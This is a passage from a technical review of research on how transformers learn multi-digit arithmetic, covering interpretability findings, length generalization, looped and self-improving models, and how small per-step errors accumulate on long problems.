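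Bai and colleagues then worked out much of how the successful model multiplies. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. In this model, each head in the first layer picks out a pair of digits, usually one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer read from the earlier positions that hold the products needed for that digit.

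The hundreds digit, for example, requires a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the smaller products that determine the carry. The model has already combined a₁ with b₁ and a₀ with b₂ at the position where it read b₂, and a₂ with b₀ at the position of b₀. The second layer collects all of these at once. The result looks a lot like a computation graph, with text positions as the nodes and attention as the arrows.

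When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question, the middle digits of the failed model's answer did not change as they should, and the researchers could not accurately decode the running sums from the model's internal values. The model had quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but no others. Training changes a network in small steps that each reduce its errors slightly, and Bai and colleagues think this model reached a point from which no small step led towards the right connections.

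To test that explanation, they added a second goal to the ordinary training of the two-layer model. While writing each digit, it also had to predict the running sum for that column, which for 12 × 34 would be 8, then 10, then 4. In training, the quantity to minimize became

L = L(next token) + λ · average of (zₖ − tₖ)²

where zₖ is the model's prediction of the running sum tₖ and λ sets how much these predictions count. The model then got 99% of the products right without ever seeing any written working. Its attention heads stored and retrieved products in a similar way, although one head had also learned to look at all the relevant digits simultaneously.

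These experiments show that a two-layer transformer is large enough to multiply four-digit numbers, and that the failing model lacked a way to find the method. But in both successful cases, someone who already knew the method supplied its intermediate results as a training signal. This matters for the easy-to-hard argument because a model trained only on correct final answers may never learn the steps that lead to them. The test problems were all the same size as the training problems, so the experiments don't show how the successful models would handle longer numbers.

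Ordinary training can succeed, however. Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, without having the model write out intermediate steps, by adding layers and having it write the answer from right to left. Extra layers alone gave 79.1%, and reversing the answer alone gave 0%. Bai and colleagues had also used right-to-left digits and extra layers, so it isn't obvious why their 12-layer model failed. The amount of data may be one reason. The training that Qiu and colleagues describe implies about 320,000 different problems, four times as many as Bai and colleagues used.

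### Is long-range dependency the real obstacle?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that each digit of the answer depends on digits scattered across the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing numbers in a single line, not from multiplication itself.

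Wei lays out binary multiplication as a grid, with the product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours. Wei trained a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell follows the same local rule, to carry out these steps. It has only 321 parameters and learned from numbers of up to 6 binary digits. It made no mistakes on any test, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

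The comparison with Bai's model is uneven, though, because Wei's grid starts with all the digit products computed and in place, and the automaton was trained on the correct next state for many intermediate states of the grid. It had to learn only to shift, add and carry in binary, whereas Bai's transformer also had to learn which digits to multiply.

The small transformers Wei trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly in training, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the step repeatedly on larger grids. So a better layout is not enough for a transformer. Wei accepts this and makes a claim about the layout and the type of network together. That claim is compatible with Bai's finding, which concerns a transformer reading digits in a line.

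In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) kept the transformer and the single-line format and changed only the spacing between digits. They trained a six-layer model on a million products of four-digit numbers, without intermediate steps. It got 1% right when the digits had no spaces between them, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space between adjacent digits. The spaces roughly double the distance between the digits, so distance in the text can't be the main obstacle.

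Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces between digits help by giving the model a separate position for computing the next digit. A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, that position holds the previous digit, and the network must use it both to represent that digit and to compute the next one. The researchers have not yet tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that any additional token allows, and they ran the version without spaces only once.

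The spaced model learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, and it appears to compute carries. At the space before each digit, its internal values lie roughly on a ring, at a position that corresponds to the carry into that column. To check that the model uses this information, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same column sum but different carries, and copied the values at one space from one problem to the other. For the fourth digit from the right, copying the values after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer to the digit implied by the other carry 84% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the space holds the carry itself or the running sum, and in some other columns the copying worked only partly. The model's remaining mistakes are nearly always off by one, as they would be if its carry were slightly wrong.

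### Learning the digits in an unexpected order

A person learning to add starts with the units, because the carry moves from right to left. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers can learn the digits in the opposite order. They trained the models to add four numbers of up to three digits each and tracked the errors at every digit. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. Writing the answer backwards, so that the units came first, did not change this order and made learning slower. Models trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

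Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, the numerator of the relative information gain that Dziri and colleagues used. Knowing the first digit of one of the four numbers helps predict the first digit of the total, since a number in the nine hundreds makes a large total more likely. Knowing one number's units digit doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because if that number ends in 7 and the other three are random, all ten final digits are equally likely.

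That changes if the carry is known. If the units column carries nothing, its sum is at most 9, so if one of its digits is 7, the final digit must be 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues prove that each lower digit is informative in this way once the carry out of its column is known. They hypothesize that a model first learns the one strong correlation, at the thousands digit, and has to represent carries to improve on it. The carries would then make the next digit down learnable, and so on.

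The results of interfering with the high digits fit this. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also tried keeping the correct answers but stopped training the model to predict the thousands digit. The error on each of the lower digits still stayed near 90%, which is chance. Learning the lower digits seems to depend on learning the highest one first, at least when adding four numbers.

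Adding two numbers seems to work differently. Qiu and colleagues found that their model learned the units digit much faster than the others, and took this as evidence that transformers learn arithmetic like humans do. Correlations between single digits can't explain this, because with two random numbers, too, knowing one units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the total. The model probably learned it quickly because two digits have only 100 combinations, which are easy to memorize, while four have 10,000. The order of learning may therefore depend more on which patterns are easiest to learn in a particular dataset than on how transformers learn in general.

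The order in which a model learns also doesn't determine the method it ends up with. A student could learn to estimate totals before learning to carry and still eventually add correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for lasting damage, and found it when they trained a model to sort four numbers. The model learned to compare the digits in parallel, although a later digit should matter only when the earlier ones are equal.

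The model sometimes swaps digits between numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, it might write 6582 and 6689. Such errors occurred in 6.63% of lists where the last digits were in the opposite order to the numbers, as they are here, and in 3.61% of lists where the two orders matched. The model's overall error rate on ordinary lists was 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues use "shattered compositionality" mainly for cases like this, in which partly learned skills interfere with one another. The effect is small, but it shows that a model can have every skill a task needs and still use one where it should use another.

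Larger models still learned the highest digits of a sum first, whereas people start with the units. This was true of a model with 100 million parameters and of Pythia-1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Having the model write out its working in either of two kinds of scratchpad changed the course of learning, but neither kind led it to learn the units first.

### How pretrained models add and subtract

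Language models trained on general text may learn different methods from models trained only on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models trained on general text: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than memorizing the answers or following a single algorithm.

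Llama 3 does arithmetic by combining neurons that each narrow down the answer. For example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the probability of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder of a number after division, to patterns in its digits, or to the size of one of the inputs. If one neuron raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180 and another does the same for numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and a few more neurons can single out 158.

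About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a known type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could still solve some of these problems, partly because other rules supported the right answer. When the model made a mistake, it usually had relevant rules, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

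*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a method much closer to an algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model adds their rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. On the 10-number circle, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The 100-number circle and the line help determine the rest of the number.

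In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, the next few layers build the representation of the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the exact computation that combines the rotations, and they say the clock method may be only one of several the models use.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every tenth number can be described either as a rule about last digits or as part of a circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as one part of a larger mechanism. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in multiplication, it was nearly always off by an even number. Circles might also explain this pattern, since a model that gets the circle of two right and the circle of five wrong would make such errors, but nobody seems to have checked whether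 this happens in Qwen3.5-2B.

Later work has found that models also use this machinery for tasks other than plain sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could move six places around it. Just 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and copying in the other direction made it answer 14.

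Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use a common set of neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed at it in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. This suggests that the model has the skill but fails to activate it properly. However, the copied neurons are late in the network, where the answer is already present, so the correction may partly come from copying the answer itself.

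Training details influence the method here too. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that circular patterns appear in the number representations of very different language models, but that in models that learn addition from scratch, whether they appear depends on how the text is split into tokens.

### Can an unfamiliar procedure still be compositional?

Claim B requires the computation inside a model to follow some decomposition of the problem, though not necessarily the schoolbook one. The model must have parts that do the same job in many different problems, and it must combine them in a regular way.

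Bai's successful model passes that test. It doesn't write out rows, and it computes many digit products in parallel, but it produces the same kinds of intermediate results as a person would and retrieves each one where it is needed. Llama's method for calculating months also passes, since a general adder feeds into a separate step that names the month. Dziri and colleagues were right that a model can lack the textbook procedure, but that alone doesn't show that the model is matching patterns.

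The bag of heuristics is harder to classify. Its parts are reusable, and combining a rule about size with a rule about last digits is a kind of composition. But many of the rules apply only to a limited range. For example, a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is 15,000. Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers small enough to fit in one token, and they warn that models may work differently if they read one digit at a time. A model might apply the same rules to each group of digits in a longer number and pass carries between the groups, but they did not test this.

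Having the right parts does not guarantee the right answer either. Llama 3.1 8B often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues found that in 63% of the tests on such questions, claim B held, in that the model computed the correct sum (here 30), but it then failed to turn the sum into a month.

Bai's two models had the same architecture and saw the same multiplication problems, but only one learned to use the easy steps that make up hard problems. The structure of multiplication was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. This casts doubt on premise 3 of the easy-to-hard argument, that training on easy problems helps with hard ones because the hard ones consist of easy steps.

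Even a model with reusable parts needs the right training data to combine them. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 59, like hours on a clock. Some sums gave the numbers directly, and others required the model to look up the value of a variable, as in b = 17, b + 19. The researchers left about 30% of the possible number pairs out of training in every form, and the model still added 99.4% of those pairs correctly. It used the same component to add in both cases, and that component was 99.94% accurate on its own. But to add two variables reliably, the model needed training data with at least one two-variable sum for every five sums of plain numbers.

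## Can a transformer trained on short problems solve longer ones?

Researchers tested nearly all the small multiplication models on numbers no longer than those in training. Longer numbers are a stricter test. Column addition applies one rule in every column: add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. The rule has only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and sums of two-digit numbers include all of them. A model that has learned the rule from short numbers should therefore be able to add longer ones, an ability researchers call length generalization. This is the most favourable form of the easy-to-hard argument, because the longer problems require no new steps.

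Ordinary transformers trained on short problems usually fail on longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

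### How a model loses its place

Attention alone does not register word order very well, so designers usually add a position signal. In the simplest scheme, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position. Suppose a model is trained only on sums the length of 49+07=056, where the units digits of the two numbers being added are the second and fifth characters. If each number gets an extra zero in front, the same sum becomes 049+007=0056, and those digits move to the third and seventh positions. A digit now stands where the plus sign used to be, and the last three characters occupy positions that never occurred in training.

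Shintani (2026) made this change in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). A one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums got 92% of them right in the usual format but 0.08% with the extra zeros.

Other schemes encode the distance between tokens, but the difficulty remains because that distance also changes with problem length. The two units digits are three characters apart in a two-digit sum and 51 apart in a 50-digit sum. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested unfamiliar distances separately from unfamiliar positions. They kept the text at 256 tokens and trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay. Models using rotary position embedding (RoPE), the standard scheme in large language models, performed worst with new delays, and models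 with no position signal performed best. A transformer can work out some of the order without a signal because each position receives information only from earlier ones.

Very small models do worse without the positional signal. Shintani's model without it got only 9% of two-digit sums right even in the familiar format, probably because a single layer of attention treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection.

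### What goes wrong after the layout

Shintani then fixed one problem at a time to see what remained. Adding two-digit sums written in the three-digit layout to the training data raised accuracy on such sums to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums such as 241 + 320 stayed at or near zero.

The hundreds digit seems to have been the next obstacle. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. The model treated that digit as a sign of a carry. After training on examples that targeted this error, the model got the top two digits of the answer right in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of sum, while repeating old examples had almost no effect. But only 2.5% to 4.5% of the full answers were right, because the model attached the wrong tens and units to the correct upper digits.

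Shintani calls this last problem a failure of recombination. Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54% to 70%, compared with 31% to 42% after the same amount of other training. In a slightly larger model, accuracy reached 72% to 75%. When that model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error at least 95% of the time.

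These repairs all relied on extra examples chosen to correct particular errors, so they help diagnose the failure but don't show a model generalizing from two digits to three. The models are also tiny, but the carry error points to a general difficulty. "The hundreds digit is the carry from the tens column" is a correct rule for every two-digit sum, so two-digit data can't refute it. If a model does generalize to longer numbers, something else must have led it to learn place value, such as its architecture, the format of the data or the way it was trained.

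Longer training does not reliably help transformers solve longer problems. Dziri and colleagues found that it did not help GPT-3, and *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that it can hurt. In that paper, language models' performance on texts longer than their training texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, substantially reduced the decline.

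### Reversed digits and place-value labels

One early fix was to write numbers backwards, with the units first. The model then needs only two digits and a carry to produce each digit of the sum. In the usual order, the first digit it writes can depend on a carry that starts in the units. Researchers also often pad numbers with zeros to a common length so that digits of equal place value line up.

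Labeling digits by place value can help a transformer solve longer problems than those it was trained on. Abacus embeddings (McLeish et al., 2024) label each digit by its position within its number. Position coupling (Cho et al., 2024) gives the same label to all digits with the same place value. In 653+049=0702, the 3, the 9 and the final 2 share a label, so the model can find the digits it needs by matching labels, however far apart they are. Long numbers still need labels that short ones would not use, so designers start the count at a random value during training to expose the model to those labels.

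*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reviews these formats and labels and reports that they extend models to problems two to seven times as long as those in training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on sums of up to 40 digits, and it got over 98% right at 100 digits. With position coupling, accuracy exceeded 95% on numbers six to seven times as long as those in training. Multiplication was harder. A model that wrote out its working, trained on factors of up to 10 digits each, got at least 79% right for factors of up to 20 and 15 digits.

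The gains were also unreliable. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues note in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) that success in the work by Zhou and colleagues depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Shintani's simplified versions of the place-value schemes improved accuracy on individual digits, but almost no complete answers were right in the new layout. This is not a fair test of the original schemes, because Shintani's models saw numbers of only one length.

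Writing out intermediate steps does not by itself enable a transformer to solve longer problems. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, a tiny transformer that wrote out its steps added and subtracted numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly, but scored 0% on four-digit numbers.

### Repeating the same layers

Adding a long number takes more steps than adding a short one, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer runs one block of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on longer problems without any new parameters. In the version that Kuo and colleagues studied, the internal state after t repetitions is

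H⁽ᵗ⁾ = Block(H⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + H⁽⁰⁾)

where H⁽⁰⁾ represents the original problem, which the model receives again each time.

Kuo and colleagues trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers both failed soon after 20 digits. The best looped models worked on much longer numbers, but others with the same design and similar training accuracy failed almost as soon as the numbers were longer than those in training.

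The researchers suspected that the models had come to depend on an exact number of repetitions, so they varied that number at random during training and also tried letting the models learn when to stop. The table shows averages over 32 runs.

| Repetitions in training | Accuracy at 20–60 digits | Spread across runs (standard deviation) | Longest tested length with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
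| Always 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 points | 25 digits |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 9.9 points | 20 digits |
| One per digit, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9% | 5.9 points | 25 digits |
| Learned | 45.0% | 2.7 points | 30 digits |

These scores are generous because, for each problem, the researchers counted the best answer from any number of repetitions. The model with learned stopping scored 39.2% when its own stopping rule set the number of repetitions.

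A smaller spread across runs sometimes came with worse generalization. On a sequence-copying task, replacing one repetition per symbol with learned stopping reduced the spread from 13.2 to 2.7 points but also lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.2%. The runs were more consistent because they had converged on a method that works less well on long inputs.

### Letting a model extend its own training data

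*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee et al., 2025) first trained an ordinary small transformer without position signals on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. After more training, they repeated the process with 18 digits, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

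Training a model on its own answers to progressively longer problems works only while it can already solve most problems one step harder than those it knows. Otherwise, its mistakes enter the training data and make its next answers worse, a buildup that Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. With digits in the usual order, a model that started from 10-digit sums broke down after a few rounds. A common mistake was to leave out digits, so the researchers discarded answers that were noticeably shorter than the others, and accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

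Multiplication needed more help. The model wrote out partial products and running totals, in a format much like the one Bai and colleagues later used for implicit chain of thought. It started with factors of up to five digits, and after seven rounds without filtering it got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right. Lee and colleagues then trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Combined with the length filter, voting gave near-perfect results up to nine by nine digits after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten by ten in 19 rounds, but it used the correct answers to decide which sizes the model was ready for.

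This fix comes closest to what the easy-to-hard argument requires, because the model received correct answers only to easy problems. However, the model went from 16 digits to 100 in many one-digit steps rather than one jump, and the researchers supplied the order of difficulty. The method worked poorly when they lengthened both factors by a digit at the same time.

The voting filter removes only mistakes that the models do not share, and the length filter requires knowing that harder problems have longer answers. The kinds of errors the models made, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good measure of difficulty for natural-language tasks, or even for mathematics in general.

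### Perfect generalization in 2026

Some recent systems generalize much further, and their designers built in much more of the solution. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained looped transformers with as few as 280 parameters to evaluate expressions in brackets. The paper measures difficulty by nesting depth, so (2 + 3) has depth 1 and ((2 + 3) * 4) has depth 2. In the arithmetic task, only the last digit of each result counts.

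For ((2 + 3) * 4), the model works as follows:

1. At each symbol, it counts the brackets that have opened and not yet closed. The count is highest in (2 + 3).
2. It blocks out everything else, so attention can combine only the 2, the plus sign and the 3.
3. A small network looks up the answer, 5, and the expression becomes (5 * 4).
4. The same layers run again, giving 20, of which the model keeps the 0. No brackets remain, so it stops.

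The researchers trained the models from random weights on depths 1 and 2, then tested them on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. The models that learned the training problems made no mistakes, even on inputs of more than 41,000 tokens. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of two other tasks, one with logical formulas and one with operations on short lists.

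Ordinary looped transformers trained on the same bracketed arithmetic dropped to between 10% and 23% accuracy at depth 3, where guessing gives 10%, even though the researchers supplied the number of repetitions to use. Brackets alone therefore do not explain the other model's success. That model had a built-in way to find the innermost expression, keep other symbols out of the calculation and stop at the right time. It still had to learn which symbols act as brackets, which ones to combine and the result of each single operation. Ito and colleagues note that their design does not suit long addition, where a carry can link distant columns.

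In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a more standard transformer to execute programs one step at a time in MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. The training programs were random and ran for at most 128 lines of working. The model then executed programs written by people, including binary addition and multiplication, for up to 7,552 lines without an error.

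The input contained the program for adding or multiplying, so the model had to follow a procedure, not discover one. Xu and colleagues also used the method from *PENCIL* that deletes intermediate steps once they are finished, which kept the text within the length the model was trained on. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar effect on Sudoku puzzles. It calls this significantly simpler than length generalization, because the total amount of reasoning grows but each piece stays about as long as before. It adds that generalizing to much longer inputs is still hard to achieve reliably, even with carefully tuned position signals.

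The longest sums come from a system that is not a transformer. Papazov and colleagues trained a small network that moves around a grid, like a person doing arithmetic on squared paper. It sees one cell at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. Its memory after step t is

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the symbol in the current cell and A contains a learned table of numbers for each symbol. Two more sets of tables determine what to write and where to move.

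For decimal addition, the network trained on 250 examples with numbers of up to three digits and generalized to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. For multiplication, it trained on 10,000 examples with numbers of up to five digits and generalized to 1,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the network performed every step correctly. Results varied with the training schedule, and more training did not always help.

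Numbers made of one repeated digit are a useful test because they can produce long chains of carries, which random numbers seldom do. A 2015 system called the Neural GPU, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, could add random numbers with 2,000 digits. On tests that included repeated digits, it did not succeed beyond 20 digits.

Papazov and colleagues gave the network complete recordings of a program doing sums by the schoolbook procedure. Each recording showed what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, so the network had to learn what to remember between steps. The grid provided unlimited storage and kept the digits in place.

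Even these recordings were consistent with some wrong rules. The researchers built controllers for binary arithmetic that match the program on every problem of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. Networks large enough to learn these wrong rules usually did not learn them, and nobody yet knows why. To go beyond testing, Papazov and colleagues extracted explicit rule tables from the trained networks and proved them correct for numbers of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, which apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions that the researchers support with experiments.

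### Which tasks should generalize, and from what length?

The best-known theory of length generalization, a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues, holds that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if and only if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task. RASP-L allows only operations that a transformer can easily perform at any length. As Lee and colleagues explain, the conjecture fits the results on addition, because each step of a reversed sum needs a fixed number of digits, while the first digit of an ordinary sum can depend on all of them.

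Huang and colleagues proved a formal version in 2025 for a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. To check that brackets match and never go more than four deep, for example, a program can test two conditions:

- At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4.
- At the end, the two numbers are equal.

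A C-RASP program does not depend on the length of the text. Huang and colleagues showed that an idealized learner will eventually generalize to every length on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express, but they did not establish how long the training examples must be.

Yang and colleagues address that gap. Let f(c) be the smallest length such that any two programs of size c or less that ever disagree do so on some input of that length or shorter. A learner that knows the answers to all inputs up to length f(c), and that the right program has size c or less, can rule out every false rule. With only shorter examples, it might be unable to rule out a false rule such as "the hundreds digit is the carry".

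Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate f(c), or any upper limit on it, for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting or for transformers with two or more layers. The proof turns each equation into a program that accepts some input only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide this for all equations. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, f(c) has an upper limit that grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case a learner needs examples that long.

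These are worst cases over all possible programs, so they do not mean that addition needs extremely long training examples. They also assume a perfect learner that sees every example up to the given length, whereas real training can succeed in one run and fail in the next, as it did with Kuo's looped models. But they rule out a general method for choosing a training length that guarantees success on everything longer. Papazov and colleagues prove a matching result about testing. No algorithm can take any two grid-walking programs and compute a length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement at every greater length. Inferring success on long problems from a perfect record on short ones therefore requires knowledge of the particular task or model.

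### What built-in structure says about general-purpose models

The successes show that neural networks, including transformers, can learn procedures that work far beyond their training examples. They give less support to premise 3 of the easy-to-hard argument, because the structure of the problems was not enough without help from someone who already understood the task. That person supplied place-value labels, recorded steps, brackets or a carefully graded series of problems. Claim C, that a model succeeds on new combinations of steps it has learned, can hold with such help and fail without it.

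Developers of general-purpose models cannot easily add this kind of task-specific structure. A label for place value helps with sums but has no obvious use in a legal contract, and Lee and colleagues note that such changes are often incompatible with how developers train large language models. A general-purpose model may be able to create some of the structure itself, by lining up digits in its written working or by writing a program and running it. The MicroPy experiment suggests that this could work well on tasks with a known procedure, provided the model can choose the right program and keep each step short.

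This help is harder to provide for questions without a known procedure. Ito and colleagues say that without brackets, their model would have to discover the structure of each expression, a problem their method does not address. Contested moral questions have no brackets to mark their structure, and philosophers disagree about which considerations belong together. To mark that structure in the training data, a developer would first have to settle much of what the model was supposed to work out.

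## Do models fail long problems because they reason badly or because small errors build up?

The designers in the last section helped their models find the right procedure, but a model that has one can still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake.

The difference matters for the easy-to-hard argument because more of the same practice won't teach a model to solve hard problems if it has learned the wrong procedure from easy ones, whereas a model that has learned the right procedure only needs to make fewer small errors or catch them. The experiments suggest that both causes contribute. Small errors explain many failures on long problems, but the error rate tends to rise with problem length, and on some tasks a model repeatedly gets the same few steps wrong.

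### How small errors add up

Let e be the step error rate, the probability that a model gets a step wrong when all the steps before it are right. If e is the same at every step and errors are independent, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model's chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, or roughly 0.693 / e. The table shows about how many steps a model can take before that chance drops to a given level.

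| Step error rate | 99% chance | 90% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,054 | 6,931 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model handle problems ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

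Testing a model on easy problems can miss an error rate high enough to make it fail long ones. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 single steps, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%. But at a rate of 3%, it would have only an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 steps without a mistake.

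Dziri and colleagues turned this reasoning into two propositions in *Faith and Fate*. One covers tasks that combine n separate results, as long multiplication combines its rows. Suppose each result is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the model combines them perfectly. Wrong results can still produce the right answer by luck, with probability at most c. The probability of a wrong answer is then at least

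(1 − c)(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ)

which approaches 1 − c as n grows.

The other proposition covers tasks that apply an operation repeatedly to its own output, as the list problem does. Here c is the largest probability that a model returns to the right value after a mistake. Write sₙ for the probability that the value after n steps is right. Either the previous value was right and the model made no mistake, or the previous value was wrong and the model recovered, so

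sₙ ≤ (1 − e) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

This bound falls exponentially towards c / (c + e).

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than e, because a wrong intermediate value in their tasks seldom leads to the right one by chance, so the limit is close to zero. But a model that detects its mistakes could have a much larger c. With an error rate of 1%, accuracy on long problems would level off near 50% if the recovery rate were 1%, and near 91% if it were 10%. The propositions are correct, but they predict near-certain failure only if the error rate doesn't shrink and recovery is rare. They also apply to people and any other imperfect calculator, so they can't show that transformers reason badly.

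The AI researcher Yann LeCun used a similar calculation in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most tokens are easy and that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 key tokens have an error rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of 0.001%, the chance of a perfect text is 81%. If the text doubles in length but still has 10 key tokens, the chance is 80%. With a uniform error rate that also gave 81% at 1,000 tokens, doubling the length would lower the chance to 65%. For ordinary prose, this is a good reply to the argument that small errors build up with length. It helps much less with long multiplication, where the number of steps that matter grows with every digit.

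### Slips in long additions

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested whether real mistakes follow the formula. They gave six models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors:

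- In a **misalignment**, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. With the first number shifted by one place, the sum becomes 5,679,006.
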